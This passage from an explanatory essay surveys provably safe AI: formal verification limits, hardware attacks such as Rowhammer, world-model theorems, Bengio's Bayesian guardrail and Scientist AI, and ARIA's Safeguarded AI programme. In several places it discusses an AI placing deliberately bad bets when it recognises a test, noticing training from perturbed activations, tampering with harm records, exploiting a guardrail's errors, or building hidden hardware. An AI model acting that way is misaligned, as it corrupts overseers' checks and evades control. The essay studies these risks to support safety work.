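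Hatfield-Dodds objects more generally that safety is a property of the whole system, including its social setting. Omohundro agrees, calling safety "a systems issue" when he writes about self-driving cars, and he wants manufacturers to supply computer-checkable certificates covering each level of the system. Both sides recommend the same book, Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*. They disagree about whether people can write good enough models of the levels above the software.

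### What surrounds the machine

Even the list specification depends on the machine's surroundings once somebody is trying to defeat it. Omohundro says that any security claim is relative to a specified class of attackers. For the most sensitive equipment, he would include every attacker that obeys the laws of physics. He gives the example of steel beams, where mechanical engineers have good models of bending, but an attacker who interferes with a beam's manufacture can make those models false. The formal model therefore has to include ways in which its own assumptions could fail.

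Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have already defeated some formally verified systems through the hardware. In many memory chips, certain patterns of access to one row can flip bits in the rows next to it, an effect called Rowhammer. A proof that the software checks every request against *L* assumes that the memory still contains *L*. Tegmark and Omohundro mention another attack, in which somebody adds a hidden component to a chip, and the component slowly charges up until it gives the attacker access. A proof about the chip's design doesn't cover a part that isn't in the design, so the two want protected factories and chips that are easier to inspect.

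The proof is harder for outsiders to rely on because they also have to check the machine. Dickson asks how a buyer could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Anyone can check the proof on a laptop, but checking the machine may require taking it apart, and giving inspectors that much access could create security risks.

Tegmark and Omohundro also propose sensors that detect tampering and make the device erase its secret keys. They acknowledge that this gives attackers an easy way to disable a device. That is probably acceptable for a synthesiser, since a disabled one can't make a pathogen, but it would be much worse for the hospital drug pump.

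A proof about one synthesiser does not cover the others. If 99 of 100 machines enforce the list, a person who wants a forbidden sequence will look for the one that does not. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore call for global standards that every maker of powerful hardware would have to follow. Whether governments will agree to such standards and enforce them is a political question that matters at least as much as the proof. When a commenter suggested that a hostile AI system might build its own equipment in a hidden place, Omohundro called the issue potentially huge. His long-term designs require all AI systems to run on one proven infrastructure, and he considers the period before that infrastructure is in place the most dangerous.

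Some people who think advanced AI is extremely dangerous don't ask for proof of safety. *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, from the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a proof of good behaviour is probably impossible even in principle, because people might be wrong about how the world works.

### Progress since 2024

In 2024, Ben Goldhaber and Omohundro listed 14 kinds of project, including libraries of specifications, tamper-evident sensors and secure memory. They reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD within about two years, and they recommended preparing for such tools over building large systems with existing ones.

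Formal verification has done well in software. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud business uses the proof language Lean to verify Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. This is close to the example of a computer that nobody can enter without credentials. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI to bring formal verification into mainstream software engineering after decades on the fringe. People will still have to decide whether the specification is right, because, as *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* (2025) points out, proofs give no assurance that the specification matches the world. For example, a perfectly verified access system will let a thief in if its rules give the thief access.

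Progress on physical devices has been slower. One of the 14 projects was a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Omohundro suggested separating the part that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that a lockpicker learns nothing about the correct key. Hatfield-Dodds called the lock a "beautifully compact crux" for the whole approach and bet Goldhaber $10,000 to $1,000 that the lock project wouldn't succeed. Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 if nobody has produced a verified design and at least three working copies. If somebody has, experts get until the end of 2027 to pick the lock.

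Before they settled the terms, other commenters asked what counts as picking. A custom device that works in some unexpected mechanical way probably should count, and a robot arm that takes the key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket probably shouldn't. Even for a lock, the proof needs a description of what attackers might do, and people can disagree about that description.

At those stakes, Goldhaber needed about a 9% chance of winning to break even. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant physical project to start within six months and none had.

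## A learned world model as a guardrail: Bengio's Bayesian proposal

People wrote or audited nearly all the world models described so far. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, wants a machine to learn the model from data instead. The machine would keep many rival theories of the world and use them to estimate how likely another AI system's next action is to do harm. If the risk were too high, the machine would block the action.

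In this plan the checker has the world model. It's less obvious whether the system it checks needs one too, which is claim (c). The staircase robot has no map, but a surveyor can still show that it is safe in a particular building. However, a theorem from 1970 seems to show that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them.

### The good regulator theorem

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, who worked in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback), wrote a paper called "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System". According to *A straightforward explanation of the good regulator theorem*, the paper has more than 1,700 citations, but people dispute whether it shows what its title claims.

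A heating system is a simple regulator. The weather and the heater's setting together determine the indoor temperature. Conant and Ashby count a regulator as good if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by the outcome's entropy. They prove that an optimal regulator with no needless complexity always responds to the same system state in the same way. On equally cold days, it chooses the same heater setting. Varying the setting would either make the indoor temperature less predictable or add needless complexity.

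Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model because its action depends only on the system's state, which is a very weak sense of the word. John Wentworth points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) that a regulator that copied its input to its output would qualify, however complicated the system was. A heater with only one setting would also qualify if that setting were best in all weathers. The proof also assumes that the regulator observes the state directly, so it never has to infer it. *Thoughts on the good regulator theorem* calls the main result correct but trivial.

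A good regulator also doesn't need a good target. A heater that keeps a nursery at exactly 5 degrees makes the temperature as predictable as one that keeps it at 20.

Wentworth gives conditions under which a regulator must build a model. It has to make the best possible decisions, and it has to store information before it knows what it will have to decide, keeping as little as it can. The later decisions must also be varied enough that any difference in what it has learned could affect the best choice. A robot that tours a building in the morning and always fetches tea in the afternoon only has to remember the way to the kitchen. If it could be given any task, it has to remember everything about the building that might be relevant. Wentworth proves that the smallest adequate memory is equivalent to a probability for each possible state of the system, given what the regulator has observed.

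*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) shows that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having a model. An observer might say that the staircase robot believes the floor continues until something blocks the way. That description may be helpful, but the robot's program still contains no map for an engineer to check.

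### What a competent agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a much stronger result. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states. The agent can always observe which state it is in and has at least two actions to choose from. In each state, each action leads to each next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other.

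The agent receives goals such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". A goal can also offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine or fetch an engineer". The *depth* of a goal, *n*, is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in sequence. The agent counts as competent if, for every goal up to depth *n*, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how developers built or trained the agent.

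Let *P* be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Anyone who can find out which actions the agent would choose for different goals can calculate an estimate *P̂* that satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

Suppose a robot skids on half of its trips across a wet tile, and does at least half as well as the best possible robot on goals of depth up to 101 (δ = 0.5). The estimate of the chance of a skid is then off by at most 0.1. To lower that limit to 0.01, the robot would have to be equally competent at goals of depth up to 10,001.

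The bound is much less useful for rare events. If the robot skids once in a thousand trips, the error for goals of depth 101 could be about 0.006, six times the true probability, so the recovered model might contain no skids. This is a problem for safety because many serious accidents are rare.

A researcher can estimate the chance of a skid by offering the robot two goals and letting it choose one. Both require it to cross the tile 100 times, returning to the start after each trip. One goal requires it to skid at most *r* times, and the other more than *r* times. The robot can't control whether it skids, so choosing a goal is like placing a bet. If it skids on 30% of trips, a perfect robot will bet on "more than *r*" when *r* is 10 and on "at most *r*" when *r* is 50. It changes its bet when *r* is about 30, so the researcher can infer the probability from the switching point. An imperfect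 robot may switch too early or too late, which is why the error depends on δ.

This result does not apply to short-sighted agents, which only ever have to reach their goal with their next action. If one door works 60% of the time and another works 40% of the time, such an agent should choose the first. It should make the same choice if the figures are 99% and 1%, so it only has to know which action is best, not how likely each is to succeed. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect short-sighted agent's choices place no limits on the individual probabilities.

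They also tried the method on agents that didn't meet their definition of competence. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The average error of the recovered model still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√*n* as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

Claim (c) is therefore true of agents that can pursue many different long-term goals, at least in environments like these, and false of simple reactive machines like the staircase robot. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that can't observe everything. The assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other is a more serious limitation for safety work, because it excludes environments where harm can be irreversible. For example, a robot broken by a fall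 down the stairs can't return to the landing for another 99 trials.

### A good model can serve bad aims

An agent can use an accurate world model for any purpose. For example, an agent that knows where the stairs are can avoid them or push somebody down them. The theorem even assumes that the agent is good at every goal it receives, including harmful ones.

Richens and colleagues still think the result could help with safety. Several safety proposals, including Guaranteed Safe AI, need a model of the agent's environment, but developers may build agents that act competently in environments nobody knows how to model. If the agent has already learned a model, researchers could extract it and give it to a verifier. The extracted model would become more accurate as the agent improved at long-term goals and became more dangerous.

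There are two large obstacles. The first is the number of transition probabilities, which is 2,000 in the experiment's environment (20 states, 5 actions and 20 possible next states) but would be 5 trillion in one with a million states and 5 actions. The second is that the error bound holds only if the agent does its best. An agent that recognised the questions as a test could deliberately place bad bets, which would make the extracted model wrong. The checker would then be relying on the system it was supposed to check, which is a good reason for it to learn its own model.

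### Choosing a cautious theory

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) ask us to imagine a committee of wise people, each with a different theory of the world. All the theories fit the evidence equally well, and one is true, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes on whether an action is dangerous, the member with the true theory may be outvoted. But if it always follows the member who predicts the highest risk, it will never underestimate the danger.

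Some theories are more plausible than others, so the guardrail gives each one a probability. It starts with a *prior*, the theory's probability before any observations. After each observation, it multiplies each theory's probability by the probability of that observation if the theory is true, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. The new probability is the theory's *posterior*.

Suppose the staircase robot has a guardrail of this kind, and its camera shows a dark patch ahead. The patch might be a shadow, a wet floor or a flight of stairs going down. A second sensor, which is sometimes wrong, reports that the floor is solid.

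| Theory | Prior | Chance of a "solid" reading | Posterior after one such reading | Posterior after two | Chance of harm if the robot drives on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.713 | 0 |
| Wet floor | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.300 | 0.282 | 0.02 |
| Stairs | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 0.006 | 0.9 |

Suppose the guardrail blocks any action with more than a 5% chance of harm. After one reading, the average chance of harm, weighted by the posteriors, is 0.300 × 0.02 + 0.025 × 0.9, or just under 3%. A guardrail that used this average would let the robot drive on, but one that used the most pessimistic theory would put the risk at 90% and stop the robot.

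Always using the most pessimistic theory would stop the robot everywhere, since it is always conceivable that touching the skirting board sets off a bomb. Bengio and colleagues therefore use the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. Their main bound is

*P*(*H* = 1 | *Z*, τ₀, *x*) ≤ max *P*(*H* = 1 | *Z*, τ, *x*), taken over all theories τ in *K*

The symbols mean the following:

- *H* = 1 means that harm occurs.
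- *Z* is everything observed so far.
- *x* is the present situation together with the proposed action.
- τ₀ is the true theory, which nobody knows.
- *K* is the set of plausible theories. To find it, rank the theories from the highest posterior to the lowest. A theory belongs to *K* if its posterior is at least α times the sum of its own posterior and those of all the theories ranked above it.
- α is a number between 0 and 1 that the designers choose.

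The left side is the real chance of harm, and the guardrail can in principle calculate the right side. The bound holds for all times and actions at once, with probability at least 1 − δ, if α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory.

The proof relies on the true theory's posterior rarely falling far below its prior. The chance that it ever drops below a tenth of its prior is at most a tenth, and the same holds for any other fraction δ. Unless such a drop happens, the true theory's posterior stays above α. The theory then belongs to *K*, because the sum in the definition of *K* can't exceed 1, so the maximum over *K* is at least as high as the true theory's own estimate.

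Suppose the robot really is at the top of a staircase and α is 0.009. The stairs theory has a prior of 0.1, so the bound holds with probability at least 90%. After one "solid" reading, the theory's posterior is 0.025, which is enough to keep it in *K*, and the guardrail stops the robot. After a second "solid" reading, the posterior is only 0.006, so the guardrail discards the theory and the robot drives on and probably falls. The chance of two false readings in a row at a real staircase is 4%, which is within the 10% that the bound allows.

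A smaller α makes the guardrail safer but delays the robot more. With α at 0.001, the bound would hold with about 99% probability, and the robot would need four "solid" readings before it could cross a harmless shadow.

The paper also gives a simpler rule for independent samples from an unchanging source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the chance of harm it predicts, and uses the theory with the highest product. Once there is enough data, this theory never underestimates the risk, but the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. An agent's observations also depend on its earlier actions, so they are rarely independent.

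### The exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules in a simulated game. A slot machine has ten arms, and each arm has up to ten features. A hidden list determines which features are worth a point. The agent's reward for pulling an arm is the number of valuable features it has, plus random noise. There are 1,024 possible lists, and the agent starts by treating them as equally likely. If a reward exceeds a limit, the machine explodes and the agent dies. The arms with the highest rewards are therefore the most dangerous, just as a company's most profitable choice may be unsafe. The game lasts at most 25 turns and ends early if the guardrail blocks every arm.

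The researchers ran 10,000 games with each guardrail at several blocking thresholds. For comparison, they included one guardrail that used the average over all theories and another that was given the true list, which a guardrail would not normally have.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| Cheating | Almost no deaths at low thresholds, but many at a threshold of 10% |
| Average over theories | No deaths at low thresholds, but frequent deaths at higher ones, usually with less reward than the cheating guardrail |
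| Main bound, α near 0 | Few deaths and little reward, because it blocked almost everything |
| Main bound, medium α | Similar to the average, sometimes with more deaths and less reward, sometimes with fewer deaths and more reward |
| Main bound, α near 1 | Rarely blocked anything, so deaths were frequent |
| Rule for independent data | About as cautious as the main bound with α near 0 |

The main bound did no better overall than the simple average. To be useful, α had to be much larger than the guarantee allows. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. At large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding.

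Agents still die under the cheating guardrail because risks add up over turns. An agent that takes a 10% risk on each of 25 turns has a 93% chance of dying, even though the guardrail estimates every risk perfectly. To keep the total risk below 5%, the guardrail would have to block any action with a risk above about 0.2%. The bound applies to one action at a time, so designers have to account for cumulative risk separately.

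### When every theory is wrong

The guarantee holds only if the true theory is among those the guardrail considers. In the robot example, none of the three theories includes a trapdoor under a carpet. If there were one, the sensor would detect a solid floor, more readings would only raise the posterior probability of "shadow", and the guardrail would approve a move that ended in a fall.

Bengio and colleagues note that for independent data, the posterior still settles on whichever available theories come closest to the truth. But "closest" here means best at predicting the observations, and such theories may be little help in predicting harm. For example, the "shadow" theory predicts the sensor's readings very well even when there is a trapdoor.

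Designers could include far more theories, but each would then have a smaller prior. If the true theory's prior is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires α to be below one in 100 million. Any theory with a posterior above that level could block an action on its own. Among millions of theories, at least one will often fit the evidence reasonably well and predict disaster. The paper lists excessive caution as an open problem and suggests that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour for the guardrail to learn from.

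Bengio and his colleagues also acknowledge that a complete theory of the world would be too large to compute with. They hope to prove similar bounds for partial explanations, like those people use to think through what could go wrong before they take a risk. This seems the most promising solution, because "there might be a drop under that carpet" requires no theory of anything else. But nobody has proved such a bound yet, and a person or system would still have to think of the possible danger.

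### What counts as harm

Each theory must also give a probability of harm, so harm has to mean something within each theory. The designers have to supply data about harm, but they don't have to define it formally. Bengio and colleagues leave the collection of these data to future work. They suggest that a learned system could interpret a rule written in ordinary language and keep several readings of it, each with a probability. For example, a rule against "injuring" people might or might not cover distress, and a cautious guardrail would use the stricter reading as long as it was plausible.

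The data might also be misleading. Suppose a hospital records every injury that a robot causes. One theory predicts when injuries happen, and another predicts when the hospital records them. As long as the records are accurate, both theories fit the data equally well, so no amount of such data can show which is right. Their predictions differ only for actions that interfere with the records, such as disabling a camera before an accident.

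Here the cautious rule has an advantage over a vote. If α is small enough, both theories very probably remain in *K* as long as the records are accurate. If the true theory also counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt. A successful attempt may remove this protection, because the false records would count as evidence against the true theory.

### Whether anyone can compute it

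A guardrail can calculate the posteriors exactly for three theories, but this is infeasible for theories about the real world. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training a neural network to estimate the posteriors quickly. They would use related methods to search for cautious theories, but they warn that finding the set *K* is much harder than estimating the posteriors.

The theorem is about exact posteriors, but the guardrail would use estimates from a network that nobody has verified. The agent it supervises might find actions whose risk the network underestimates, which brings back a difficulty the mathematics was meant to avoid. The paper lists this as a further open problem and has no correction for it yet.

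### The Scientist AI

A network capable enough to judge advanced agents might also have aims of its own, and could then report low risks for actions that served them. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposed the *Scientist AI*, a system that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it.

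An overview on LawZero's research page divides agency into affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. The plan is to make the system as intelligent as possible while limiting its affordances and goals. Richens and colleagues showed that a competent general agent must have a world model. The Scientist AI can work only if the converse is false, because it is meant to have an excellent world model without being an agent.

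*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the design. Its core is a Predictor, which takes a question about the world and returns a probability. Separate code, which people can audit, decides what to ask the Predictor and whether to release the answer. Two features of the training are supposed to keep the Predictor honest.

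One is *contextualization*. Ordinary language models learn to imitate human text and may pick up human aims in the process. LawZero would convert a sentence such as "the machine is offline" into "the engineer wrote that the machine is offline". The Predictor would treat the writing of the sentence as a fact and estimate separately whether the machine was offline. In Anthropic's four incidents, Claude's instructions said that it had no internet access. A well-trained Predictor should have treated this as a claim that might be mistaken, and doubted it more as replies arrived from real websites. The paper describes what contextualization must achieve but doesn't provide an algorithm for it.

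The other feature is *consequence invariance*, which means that training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers. Suppose a predictor forecasts a run on a bank, and the published forecast causes one. If developers rewarded the predictor for being right, they would also be rewarding it for causing the run. LawZero would instead train the Predictor on a fixed set of data. Data about the bank run could be used to train a later Predictor, but not to score the one that made the forecast.

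The guardrail in this design uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds by at least a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would withhold an answer that raised the risk from 1% to 2%, a log-odds increase of 0.70. It would release one that raised the risk from 50% to 60%, an increase of 0.41, although this adds ten times as many percentage points. Designers who care about the total number of accidents would need a stricter threshold when the risk is already high.

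The rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option, which Bengio and colleagues acknowledge isn't always true. A guardrail on a hospital drug pump, for example, would need a different fallback.

### How likely training is to produce a dangerous Predictor

The 2026 paper's main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, meaning one that would add too much risk of a specified harm even behind the guardrail:

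probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

If networks with random weights are grouped by how well they score on the training objective, *R* is the largest share of dangerous networks in any group. *C* is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous networks within a group. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous network would be at most one in a million.

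The argument depends on whether *C* and *R* are small. Bengio and colleagues expect *C* to be small because consequence invariance means that training should not favour dangerous networks. They expect *R* to be small because a major disaster would require many errors in the same direction. In their example, a guardrail supervises a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm to 100 users would require the guardrail to miss the danger in 100 messages to each user. If 1% of networks made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

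The theorem doesn't assume independence, and the paper calls the figure illustrative. The figure is probably a very poor guide to real networks, whose errors often have a common cause. A network that wrongly learned that flattery is harmless could miss the danger in all 10,000 messages because of that one mistake, without any plan to hurt anyone. In response to a similar worry, the paper argues that such a pattern is still rare among networks with the same score. That may be right, but nobody can calculate *C* or *R* in practice. The paper suggests training many Predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar scores. Finding many would refute the claim that *R* is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it.

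The 2024 bound compares the guardrail's estimate with the risk under the true theory, whereas the 2026 theorem measures danger by the exact posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe given the prior and the data. If the data contain no sign of a hazard, a Predictor can match the posterior perfectly, count as safe under the theorem, and still approve an action that kills people. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. They also have to assume that an ideal guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable over many answers, since small permitted risks can add up, as they did in the slot machine game.

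The theorem therefore addresses intent alignment more than outcome alignment. If its assumptions hold, it gives some reason to expect that the checker won't deceive people. Whether the checker's world model is good enough to prevent accidents depends on the data and on whether people have specified the right harms to check for.

### LawZero's work up to late 2026

LawZero began in June 2025 with $30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. In July 2026 Nvidia donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of the system. In September LawZero announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars in funding from Canada and Germany to pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and its own computing infrastructure.

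By late 2026 LawZero had published theory and some experiments on existing language models, but no working Scientist AI. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which introduced the July paper, proposes experiments to test its assumptions. The 2024 slot machine game remains the closest thing to a published test of the guardrail, and its agent had only 1,024 theories to consider, one of which was certain to be true.

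Researchers at LawZero switched off some of a language model's activations, or added random noise to them, while it processed one sentence. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion weights could easily identify it, often with perfect accuracy. Developers sometimes switch off activations during training, so a model might be able to recognise from such disturbances that it is in training. That would matter for any safety argument that relies on a model behaving the same way in training and in use, but the experiment doesn't test whether a Predictor can estimate harm.

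LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). The first is meant to be a guardrail that monitors systems such as Claude and Gemini and blocks actions that are too likely to do harm. Bengio told reporters at the launch that a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors. If so, LawZero will have to keep up with companies that spend far more on computing. A less capable guardrail might still be enough for an agent with few affordances, since judging whether a payment is safe requires much less knowledge than judging whether a new protein is safe.

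## The UK's Safeguarded AI programme, 2024 to 2026

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds ambitious research for the British government, began its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024. The programme runs until the end of 2027. It backed a method in which AI systems help experts write a world model and people review every change, and it originally aimed to use such a model in a real deployment, such as balancing a power grid. LawZero, by contrast, wants a machine to learn its world model from data. David Dalrymple, the first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, designed and directed ARIA's programme. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper, had taken over by May 2026.

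### The gatekeeper

Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, built the plan around a "gatekeeper", which lets an AI system operate only within limits that people have agreed for a particular task. The work goes roughly as follows:

1. Experts and AI systems write a mathematical model of the parts of the world that matter to the task, and a specification of what counts as safe. People review each change, as programmers review code.
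2. Developers train a controller for the task, favouring designs that are easy to verify.
3. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller meets the specification in the model.
4. A simple program, which is itself formally verified, checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the operators can deploy the controller.

Dalrymple would limit the AI systems that write models and specifications to roughly human ability, presumably so that people can follow their work. The AI systems in the later steps could be far more capable, because checking a proof doesn't require trusting the system that found it.

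The plan includes a model of the environment because, Dalrymple argues, a specification that mentions only inputs and outputs can't express "any physical kind of safety". Everything the gatekeeper approves depends on this model, so Dalrymple also wanted run-time monitors.

Dalrymple's revised *Safeguarded AI* (2024) relaxed the programme's standard for verifiers. The programme would accept proven bounds, and also estimates guaranteed to converge to the correct value only with unlimited computation, if developers also trained the system against deliberate attempts to make it fail. This allowed verifiers at Level 7 of the Guaranteed Safe AI scale, one level below those that Dalrymple and colleagues had considered strong enough.

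### One chance in 10,000

The 2024 thesis contains a sample specification. It limits the probability that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing:

E<sub>ω∼Ω</sub>( ∃*v*:*V* Harmed(*v*)(WorldModel(*S* ↦ AIController)(ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(*v*)(WorldModel(*S* ↦ DoNothing)(ω)) ) < 10⁻⁴

Suppose the AI controls the batteries in a town's homes on winter evenings. The parts of the formula then mean the following:

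- ω is one way in which everything the AI doesn't control might turn out, such as the weather, the demand for power and which cables fail. Ω is the range of possibilities, with their probabilities.
- *S* is an empty slot in the world model for whatever controls the batteries. (In the turnstile rule, *S* stood for the specification.)
- WorldModel(*S* ↦ AIController)(ω) is the course of events that the model predicts if the AI fills the slot.
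- WorldModel(*S* ↦ DoNothing)(ω) is the course of events on the same evening, with the same weather and the same broken cables, if the batteries stay idle.
- Harmed(*v*) is true if person *v* comes to harm in that course of events.
- ∃*v*:*V* means "there is at least one person *v* in the population *V*", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".
- E is an average over evenings. An evening counts as 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false, so the average is a probability. 10⁻⁴ is 1 in 10,000.

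Suppose engineers run the model for a million evenings. On 60 of them, the AI drains a battery that somebody's breathing machine needed. On 900 others, it prevents a blackout that would have hurt somebody. Only the 60 count, so the probability is 0.00006 and the AI passes. If it drained a needed battery on 150 evenings instead, it would fail, even though it prevented many more injuries than it caused. It would also get no credit for moving a blackout from a crowded street to one house, because the person in that house would otherwise have been fine.

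Observation alone can't verify this specification, because nobody can observe the same evening both with and without the AI. Suppose that in a trial the town uses the AI on half of its evenings, and somebody gets hurt on 1% of the evenings with the AI and 1% of those without it. The AI may have made no difference to anyone, in which case the probability in the formula is 0. Or it may have saved some people and hurt others, in which case the probability could be as high as 1%, a hundred times the limit. The trial results would be the same either way, so distinguishing these cases requires a causal model that can compare the same evening with and without the AI.

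An AI that never does anything scores exactly 0, so engineers also need to require it to do its job, and the thesis includes specifications of success as well as safety. Doing nothing can also be too weak a baseline. If it means leaving a plane without a pilot, everyone on board would die anyway, so an AI autopilot that crashed the plane and killed only its passengers would meet the specification. Engineers would have to compare it with the existing autopilot instead.

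They also have to choose how long each run of the model lasts. If a run covers one evening, an AI that just meets the limit has about a 3.6% chance of breaking the condition at least once in a year, assuming the evenings are independent. If it covers a whole year, the chance is 0.01%.

Dalrymple wanted limits like this to hold for every plausible starting condition, not just on average. For example, planners may know that between 20% and 60% of homes will have electric cars, but not which figures in that range are more likely. The AI would then have to stay below the limit at every figure in the range. This treats the share of homes with electric cars as Knightian uncertainty, which means assigning no probabilities to it, and treats the weather as ordinary probability.

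### A certificate that is easy to check

Running a model a million times gives an estimate, but the gatekeeper needs a proof. Dalrymple lists several kinds of *certificate*, a mathematical object that may be hard to find but makes a proof easy to check. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes a project on *supermartingale certificates*, led by Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected value never rises.

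Suppose a hospital's stock of a drug goes up by one box on 75% of days and down by one box on the other 25%, and the hospital has unlimited shelf space. Let *k* be the number of boxes. An AI system proposes the certificate

*B*(*k*) = (1/3)ᵏ

A checker has to confirm two facts. *B* is 1 when the shelf is empty and never negative. And the expected value of *B* tomorrow is no higher than its value today, because going up a box divides *B* by 3 and going down a box multiplies it by 3, and

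0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 3 = 1

The probability of ever running out is therefore at most today's value of *B*. If it were higher, the average of *B* would have to rise at some point, since *B* is 1 whenever the shelf becomes empty. With nine boxes, *B* is 1/19,683, so the hospital's risk stays below the limit of 1 in 10,000 for as long as the pattern lasts. The checker needed only a little arithmetic, and its check didn't depend on how the AI found the formula.

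If deliveries are slightly less reliable than the model assumes, and the stock goes up on only 70% of days, the true probability of running out is (3/7)⁹, or about 1 in 2,050, which is nearly five times the limit. The certificate would still pass, because the checker compares it only with the model.

### What the applied teams produced

Dalrymple wanted a demonstration in at least one narrow field, where an AI system would beat existing operations on both performance and robustness. According to the thesis, suitable fields were ones that scientists already understand and can measure in enough detail, and that small disturbances don't make unpredictable. Its suggestions included power grids, supply chains and clinical trials. These criteria suited a first attempt, but they mean that a success would have provided little evidence about environments that are hard to model.

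Nine teams took part in the applied work, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). In this first phase, ARIA asked the teams to find out what users needed and to draft models and specifications by hand, before the rest of the programme had built its tools.

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* describes a project on the power grid. Britain expects to connect millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries over the next decade. Together they could be as flexible as several large power plants, but there are too many for a central computer to direct. AI controllers could learn to coordinate them by trial and error, but grid operators won't adopt a method without safety guarantees.

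The team has published a method for training large numbers of controllers that accounts for the network's limits and for uncertainty. It has also shown how AI data centres might help keep the grid's frequency steady by adjusting how much power their processors draw. Neither result, as PSAL Oxford describes it, includes a proof of safety. The project's remaining aims were to build test problems and a software platform, and to extend the platform to the gatekeeper's workflow.

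Another project, SAILS, concerns the supply of medicines. ARIA reports on its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, that the team interviewed more than 80 people who work in drug supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of the processes involved, and identified the most promising uses. The team is now working with industrial partners. ARIA gives no figures for how well the models predict real shortages, which are needed to judge whether a guarantee based on the models would be useful.

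More of the programme's early work was theoretical. ARIA asked its theory teams for a language that could describe many kinds of system at once. A model of a hospital's drug supply, for instance, might have to combine the continuous warming of a refrigerated lorry, the discrete steps of an ordering program, and the random timing of a factory breakdown. Some of the theory projects have ended and others are still running.

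### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA originally planned to pay a single organisation £18 million to do all the programme's machine-learning research. It set an application deadline of 1 October 2025, then stopped the selection. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview from that November, Dalrymple says that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than expected. This made a dedicated team much less valuable, in Dalrymple's view, because ordinary models would soon have many of the abilities it was supposed to develop. Dalrymple also thought ARIA would probably have chosen nobody.

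ARIA then dropped the second phase of its applied work on physical systems but let existing projects finish. The second phase was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than offering everyone a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA said the approach relied on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, and that rapid progress had since proved this false.

Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the new thesis of May 2026, moves the £18 million into tools for modelling and proof. Ammann says the changes were made because AI progress has sped up and timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

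Central to the original plan was an agreement that Dalrymple hoped governments and companies would make to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees until the world had defences against hostile AI. In a simplified game-theory model, whether anyone would join depended on how long the restriction would last and how much of AI's economic value people could still get in the meantime. Dalrymple estimated that players then expected 30 years and 3% of the value, terms that none of them would want. If a successful programme changed those expectations to 13 years and 6%, each player would have reason to join as long as the others did. As agreement looked less likely, Ammann turned to making society more resilient to AI, whether or not anyone agrees to restrict it.

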